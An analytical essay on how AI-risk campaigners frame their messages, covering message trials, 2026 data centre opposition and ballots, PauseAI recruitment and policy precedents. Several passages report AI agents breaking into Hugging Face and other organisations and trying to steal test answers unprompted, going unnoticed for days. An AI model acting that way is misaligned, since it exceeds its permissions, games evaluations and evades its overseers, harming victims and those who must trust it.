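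In 2020, Parrish Bergquist and colleagues asked nearly 2,500 Americans to compare packages of policies. People were more likely to support a climate package if it also included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a guaranteed job.

These results are compatible because Bernauer and McGrath changed only the reason given for a policy, while Bergquist and colleagues changed what people would get from it. Many Americans want a higher minimum wage anyway, so some of the extra support probably came from people who merely tolerated the climate measures, though their support would still help to pass a law.

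If the same is true of AI, telling parents that a pause would protect their children may achieve little. Parents might be more interested in a bill that restricts children's chatbots and also requires tests of the most powerful models. Campaigners could then link the two dangers in one bill without persuading parents that a chatbot's failure foreshadows human extinction. The packages also had a drawback, since each added policy can drive away someone who dislikes it.

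AI campaigners propose giving people two reasons for concern and claiming that they are connected, for example by telling parents about chatbots and then about superintelligence. Neither climate study tested quite this. Bernauer and McGrath replaced one reason with another, and Bergquist and colleagues combined policies. Both studies also measured stated support, so the gap between what people say and what they do applies to them as well.

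### Why the rankings differ

Jobs messages came first in Seismic's trial and environmental messages came first in Social Change Lab's, but the results conflict only slightly, because Seismic didn't test environmental messages. The trials also took place in different countries, five months apart. Social Change Lab's lower score for jobs fits Seismic's own focus groups, where people saw losing a job as something to deal with themselves. Neither result shows whether an American campaigner should lead with jobs or data centres.

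Extinction came last in both trials, among Americans who had to choose between messages and among Britons whom the lab scored on willingness to act. That agreement makes the finding more credible than either trial would alone. The finding is also consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because people can become more worried about extinction after reading about it and still be less willing to act on it than on a data centre.

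One explanation is that people can see what to do about a data centre, because local officials can refuse it permission. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) compared 17 ways to encourage climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one, which raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, stressed that people could succeed by acting together and would feel good about it. A message that everyone may die, with no believable way to prevent it, gives people no such encouragement. If this explains extinction's low score, campaigners could improve the message by adding something useful to do, whereas people's aversion to thinking about death would be much harder to overcome.

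Messages about data centres and children may also do well because people can picture their neighbours and families being affected. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people. Approaches that stressed why the issue mattered to people the participants knew were best at getting them to share news articles. This gives some support to Seismic's advice to stay close to people's lives, at least for an action as easy as sharing an article.

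The low ranking for extinction may be out of date. Seismic did its fieldwork in October 2025 and Social Change Lab in March 2026, so both had finished before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Opinion can follow the news closely. When a scandal broke over sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, participants in Social Change Lab's trial wrote more angry comments about child safety. The Engagious groups suggest that a real incident can similarly raise concern about catastrophic risk, but nobody has repeated either ranking since July.

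The averages could also hide a message's effect on the few people who matter most to a small movement. Unlike a petition, which needs many people to do very little, a group like PauseAI needs a few people to give up their evenings for months. If a message about extinction left 98 readers in 100 unmoved and turned the other two into organisers, it would still score badly on Seismic's ranking and probably on the lab's index. To check for this, researchers would have to follow participants long enough to see who joined a group and stayed.

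### The missing trial

None of these studies compared a linked message with each of its parts alone, and no published trial on AI seems to have done so. Engagious told every participant the whole story, while Hoes and Gilardi showed the two kinds of headline to different people. Whether linking the dangers makes people more willing to act or puts them off is therefore untested.

A trial that could decide between them would not be complicated. Researchers would divide people at random into five groups and give each group an article of the same length:

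- a neutral article about AI;
- one about a present harm, such as a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide;
- one about extinction;
- one that described both without connecting them;
- one that described both and explained why a company that can't control a chatbot may also fail to control a far stronger system.

Comparing the last two articles would show whether the explanation has any effect beyond that of mentioning more harms. The researchers should write several versions of each article so that one bad sentence could not ruin a whole group's results, as nearly happened with Seismic's mental health theme. They could also add the Hugging Face story to half the articles in each group, to separate the effect of a real incident from that of the link.

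Afterwards, all participants would see two real petitions, one for safety tests of children's chatbots and one for a pause on frontier models. Each group would need its own web links so that the researchers could trace every signature, which Battiston and colleagues could not do. The researchers could also let participants donate part of their payment, and ask them a month later whether they had joined a group or contacted a politician.

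The trial would have to be fairly large. If a quarter of people signed after reading about the present harm alone, close to the overall rate in Social Change Lab's trial, the researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Recruiting all 6,250 people would cost tens of thousands of dollars at the prices in the lab's funding proposal. Detecting a rise to only 27% would take about 7,500 people in each group. Climate messages tend to have effects of around that size on attitudes, so a small trial that found no difference would prove very little.

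If the linked article won more signatures than articles about either danger alone, frame bridging would have worked. But linking the dangers might instead lose some signatures for chatbot tests, because extinction sounded far-fetched, and gain some for a pause. That would give a child-safety group good reason to leave extinction out and PauseAI good reason to keep it in.

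## What moved people in practice, and what policy followed

In 2026 many people took action on AI of their own accord, most of them to try to stop a data centre. Far fewer volunteered to campaign against the risk of extinction from AI, though their numbers jumped after two alarming events. Because no researcher assigned these people a message, their reasons are harder to identify than in an experiment. But they gave up evenings and cast votes, which shows more commitment than answering a survey.

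### Campaigns against data centres

Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes one of the quickest campaigns, in New Brunswick, New Jersey. In February more than 300 people crowded into a council room built for 80. They had learned of a planned data centre less than two weeks earlier. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from its plan for the site and restore the park it had originally intended.

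The number of local opposition groups more than doubled from 396 in the first three months of the year, then levelled off at 843, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). In July, the groups held 142 protests in 42 states over one weekend. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, according to ZNetwork.

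Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, nearly matching the whole of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). From April to June, it blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports $64 billion in halted investment, while the data service Heatmap Pro counts about $130 billion cancelled, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost, so any total depends partly on how researchers treat the rest.

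A delayed project may still go ahead, but Heatmap Pro found that developers eventually cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Fortune (2026). The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026.

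### The November ballots

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided on local measures about data centres. They backed new limits or rejected a project in 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #85*. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports 40 of 41, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports 44 of 45, with two more undecided. The tallies probably differ over what counts as a separate measure, since one Ohio city alone voted on four zoning changes. All three include only one win for the industry, which Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) places in Harwood, North Dakota. The same article reports that 77% of voters across all the measures sided against data centres.

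Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta a year earlier.

Ohioans talked most about electricity bills, then noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about superintelligence. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters she did not oppose AI in general.

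Many of the measures are also modest. Several apply only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects most of those in Ohio to continue. National Law Review, which writes for the industry's lawyers, suggests that owners of existing data centres could charge higher rents because new competitors will find it harder to build.

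The campaigns had a larger effect on politicians. Levy's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stricter regulation of data centres and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. David Crowley, now Wisconsin's governor-elect, had opposed any moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him on it. After the vote, Josh Hawley, a conservative senator from Missouri, backed a national moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). The industry did not get a friendlier candidate when Alex Bores lost the June primary. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI safety bill and also wanted a moratorium on data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

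More than half of voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice, but larger shares named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement, so it would be a mistake to credit AI with the Democrats' victory. Wiblin guesses that AI came fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Politicians could still gain by turning against data centres, because few voters would punish them for it.

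### After Hugging Face and Coxon

PauseAI was gaining roughly 50 volunteers a week before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The figure then doubled to about 100, and it reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned, according to Formosa Deportiva. That was a large gain for a group whose marches drew a few hundred people, but tiny compared with Coxon's audience. People viewed his post more than 170 million times within days, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, so PauseAI gained about four volunteers for every million views. Some viewers must have acted in other ways, but most probably did nothing.

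The public also began to rank AI higher among political issues. According to the newsletter thezvi, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that AI's salience rose as much in one week in September as in the whole previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. In the same polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses.

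The change was most striking in Congress. Nate Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to meet one representative and at least six turned up, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Representative Greg Casar had already become worried about extinction from reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, one senator asked whether to outlaw recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more capable AI. This account comes from an observer who shares the safety movement's concerns and noted that the senators did not necessarily go as far as discussing extinction.

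These events don't overturn the experimental finding that messages about extinction mobilised people least. PauseAI's sign-ups came from a small number of unusually committed people, and data centres still mobilised far more people in 2026 than extinction did. But the experiments were run before the break-in, and the same messages might have done better if tested in September.

The break-in made Coxon's warning easier to believe. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the agents tried to steal the answers to a test without being told to, and OpenAI took several days to notice. Coxon thought the public had listened because of the recent cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton had no such incident to point to when he warned about AI in 2023.

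However, the break-in alone only doubled PauseAI's sign-ups. They rose much more when a man quit his job and said plainly that AI could kill everyone. The AI executives' call for slower development a few days later may also have brought in some volunteers. So an incident may not be enough without somebody credible to explain it. This is somewhat encouraging for Soares, since the explanation that worked was blunt.

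Nobody has published figures on how many of the new volunteers stayed. Wiblin expects Congress will need another shock, at least as large, before it passes strong rules over a presidential veto. If he is right, a campaign about extinction risk would have to keep its recruits between shocks it can't predict.

Not everyone who grew more worried in the autumn was worried about extinction. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK found handing out leaflets in Brixton easier than ever, but many passers-by wanted to talk about schoolchildren losing the ability to think, or sloppy work in offices. Young people mentioned "killing everyone" more often. Existential risk also did better among the young in the Seismic Foundation's message test. Americans who support a pause also have mixed reasons. In polling by JUST Capital, a non-profit that studies corporate conduct, 21% of pause supporters most wanted companies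 to deal with data privacy and security, and 20% with safety, loss of control or AI causing harm.

### Did fear of losing control fall or hold steady?

Accounts of the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey conflict on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. One reports a drop from 67% to 36% in two years, which, if true, would mean that years of warnings about extinction had failed badly. But in the foundation's own paper, Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey and a 2023 British government survey, and describe such concern as "holding steady" at around 60%.

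Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each country in June 2025. A single round of interviews can't show a fall over two years, so the 67% must come from an earlier survey, perhaps with a different question. Asking people whether an AI takeover concerns them will get different answers from asking whether they expect one. The steady figure is therefore more credible, although it also combines polls with different wording.

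Neither figure covers 2026, when Americans became more negative about AI well before the break-in at Hugging Face. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had cooled after improving for two years, especially among young adults. By June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier, TechSpot reports.

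Shor's 64% in September was only slightly above the older figure of about 60% for concern about losing control. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that public attention to the danger changed more that autumn than the number of people who believed in it. That would help explain why politicians reacted so quickly, since many voters already half-believed the warning.

### Laws that grew beyond their first purpose

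Voters have now shown they will act on data centres, but limiting construction doesn't restrict what companies train. Campaigners who start with present harms hope the resulting laws will be broadened. Britain's Online Safety Act is a promising example.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for years to make the companies responsible, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act 2023 goes well beyond self-harm. It requires platforms to deal with many kinds of illegal material and lets Ofcom, the regulator, fine them. Ministers have since added offences and, after people used Grok to make sexualised images, extended the law to AI chatbots. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act,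 but the government refused.

A child's death led to a broad law that can be extended without a new campaign each time. But every extension so far concerns what people see or do online. Ofcom has no power to inspect a model that a company uses only internally, and the aim of protecting children would not naturally lead Parliament to grant that power. The Act was also slow to arrive, passing nearly six years after Molly's death.

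California came closer to covering both dangers in 2025, when its governor signed a law on companion chatbots and another on the most advanced AI models within weeks of each other. The second, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Scott Wiener wrote it as a milder successor to his vetoed bill, SB 1047, so it did not grow out of the chatbot law. Concern about children may have made legislators more willing to regulate AI, but people still had to draft and fight for the rules on catastrophic risk separately.

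European campaigners against genetically modified crops went further and won restrictions on the technology itself. The first shipments arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people could probably catch mad cow disease from beef. The disease was unrelated to genetic modification, but it destroyed trust in official assurances about food. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets stopped selling the products, several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the EU then approved no new ones for several years. In 2018 European farmers grew modified crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

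The campaign against genetically modified crops is the best precedent for a broad coalition behind a pause. Small groups of protesters helped to start it. Some supporters worried about health, others about wildlife, small farms or corporate power, but they could stay together because keeping the crops out satisfied all of them. AI differs in that many people use it every day, whereas shoppers gained little from modified food and supermarkets could drop it cheaply.

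Europe's restrictions also worked for Europeans even though Americans kept planting the crops, whereas a European ban on superintelligence would protect nobody if an American company built it. Most of the feared health effects never appeared, so Anton Leicht could use the same case to warn that a popular movement can win strict rules that don't address a real danger.

### Limits that leave the danger in place

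The Center for AI Safety doubts that restricting data centres will prevent a catastrophe. If some states block construction, companies will build in others, and if the whole country blocks it, they will build abroad. Engineers can also make models more capable without more computing power by improving training methods. AI could therefore become dangerous before a shortage of data centres holds it back.

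The argument is strong against local bans but weaker against widespread ones. Goldman Sachs told investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Companies could not quickly move that much construction because securing power and land takes so long. A delay of a year or two could matter to people who think safety research needs more time. But nobody would have planned the delay for that purpose, and companies could use their scarce computing power to train new models rather than serve customers.

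The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how a movement can win its most popular demand while the larger danger remains. In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world. Scientists found radioactive strontium-90 in milk and in children's teeth, and many parents joined the campaign against testing. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. To win support from his generals and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

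The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), credits the movement with helping to bring about the treaty, but describes how quickly it shrank afterwards, as many supporters thought the danger had eased and many activists turned to opposing the Vietnam War. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. The treaty was still worth having, since it protected children from fallout and made later agreements easier. But concern about fallout had drawn many members to the movement, which lost much of its strength once the fallout had mostly gone.

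AI companies can now offer a similar bargain. After the midterms, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it develops data centres, and an industry group pledged to avoid straining local power and water supplies. A House committee had already voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. If these measures worked, they would address many of the Ohio voters' complaints while letting the companies train the same models. A campaign based on electricity bills might then end, though residents who object to the data centres themselves would keep opposing them.

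### What makes a win last

Even a limit on data centres can be temporary. A ZNetwork article written from the campaigners' side compares a Dutch campaign with an Irish one and argues that a win lasts when elected politicians write it into law.

In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Officials had negotiated with the company for two years without naming it publicly. Residents organised a petition, Extinction Rebellion members occupied the public hall of the council building, and allies lobbied the national parliament. The council approved the project anyway that December. But within months the government imposed a moratorium on new data centres of this size, and a party opposed to the project won a majority on the council. The Senate blocked the sale of state-owned land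 that Meta needed, and in July 2022 the company gave up. The Netherlands later restricted data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites.

Irish campaigners also had an early success when Apple abandoned a $1 billion project in 2018 after a long court case. The government responded with a law that let large planning applications bypass local councils. Campaigners then united behind a bill for a moratorium. Parliament did not impose a moratorium, but in 2021 the grid operator stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin because it feared blackouts. The pause ended in December 2025, and environmental groups are now suing to overturn the rules that replaced it. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity last year, up from 5% a decade earlier.

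ZNetwork's explanation is plausible. The Irish pause depended on a technical problem, so it could end once the operator was willing to connect data centres on new terms, whatever the public thought. To end the Dutch limits, politicians would have to reverse a decision they had made in public. But the Dutch campaigners had an unusual advantage, because the state owned some of the land. The difference in duration is also still small, since the Dutch rules are less than five years old and the Irish pause lasted about four.

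American campaigners have won some limits that are harder to reverse than others. Voters in several Ohio towns put limits into their city charters, which councils can't easily change. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more through an executive order, which a later governor could cancel.

### Which measures serve both causes

Campaigners who want to reduce existential risk by applying pressure over present harms therefore have to choose their demands carefully. Some measures can help with both if legislators write them broadly enough.

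| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Can find chatbots that encourage suicide or give biased answers | Helps if testers also look for deception and attempts to escape, including in unreleased models |
| Incident reporting | Reveals injuries and faulty products | Helps if companies must report what happens inside their own systems |
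| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Encourages caution, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Lets staff expose hidden harm to users | Lets staff expose hidden failures of control |
| Age limits on chatbots | Protects children | None |
| Making data centres pay for grid upgrades | Keeps other customers' bills down | None |
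| Moratorium on data centres | Spares local land, water and power | Slows the growth of computing power where it applies |
| Security against theft of models | Little | Makes it harder for others to obtain dangerous systems |
| Limits on automated AI research | Little | Slows the process that many experts fear most |

A law that required testing only before release would not have covered one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, because it had not been released. A reporting law would have helped only after OpenAI noticed the escape. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations, in some cases months earlier. To help against loss of control, a reporting law would also have to require companies to monitor their models. The researcher Alex Turner asked senators for something close to this in a statement for the hearing on rogue AI: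 rapid incident reports, liability, protection for whistleblowers and containment that starts during training.

Courts may establish liability before Congress does. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, has sued OpenAI over the break-in, and Adam Raine's parents have sued it over his death. A win in either case would give companies a reason to control their systems better, and neither case requires a judge to decide how likely extinction is.

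Several of the shared measures also have a realistic chance in Congress. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A bill would need broad support, because it takes 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. The Democrats will have at least 56 seats in the Senate and 250 in the House. Wiblin suggests attaching AI measures to bills that the president can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence budget.

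Some measures against existential risk would make present harms worse, at least in the view of the people who suffer them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to prepare for AI that automates its own development. If the risk became severe, they would push companies to move resources from the most dangerous research into safety or into spreading existing AI faster. They also warn that a backlash could produce broad and, in their view, poorly reasoned bans on data centres. A safety researcher might welcome most of this plan, but a worker who fears that existing AI will take her job would have good reason to oppose it, as would the residents of Piqua.
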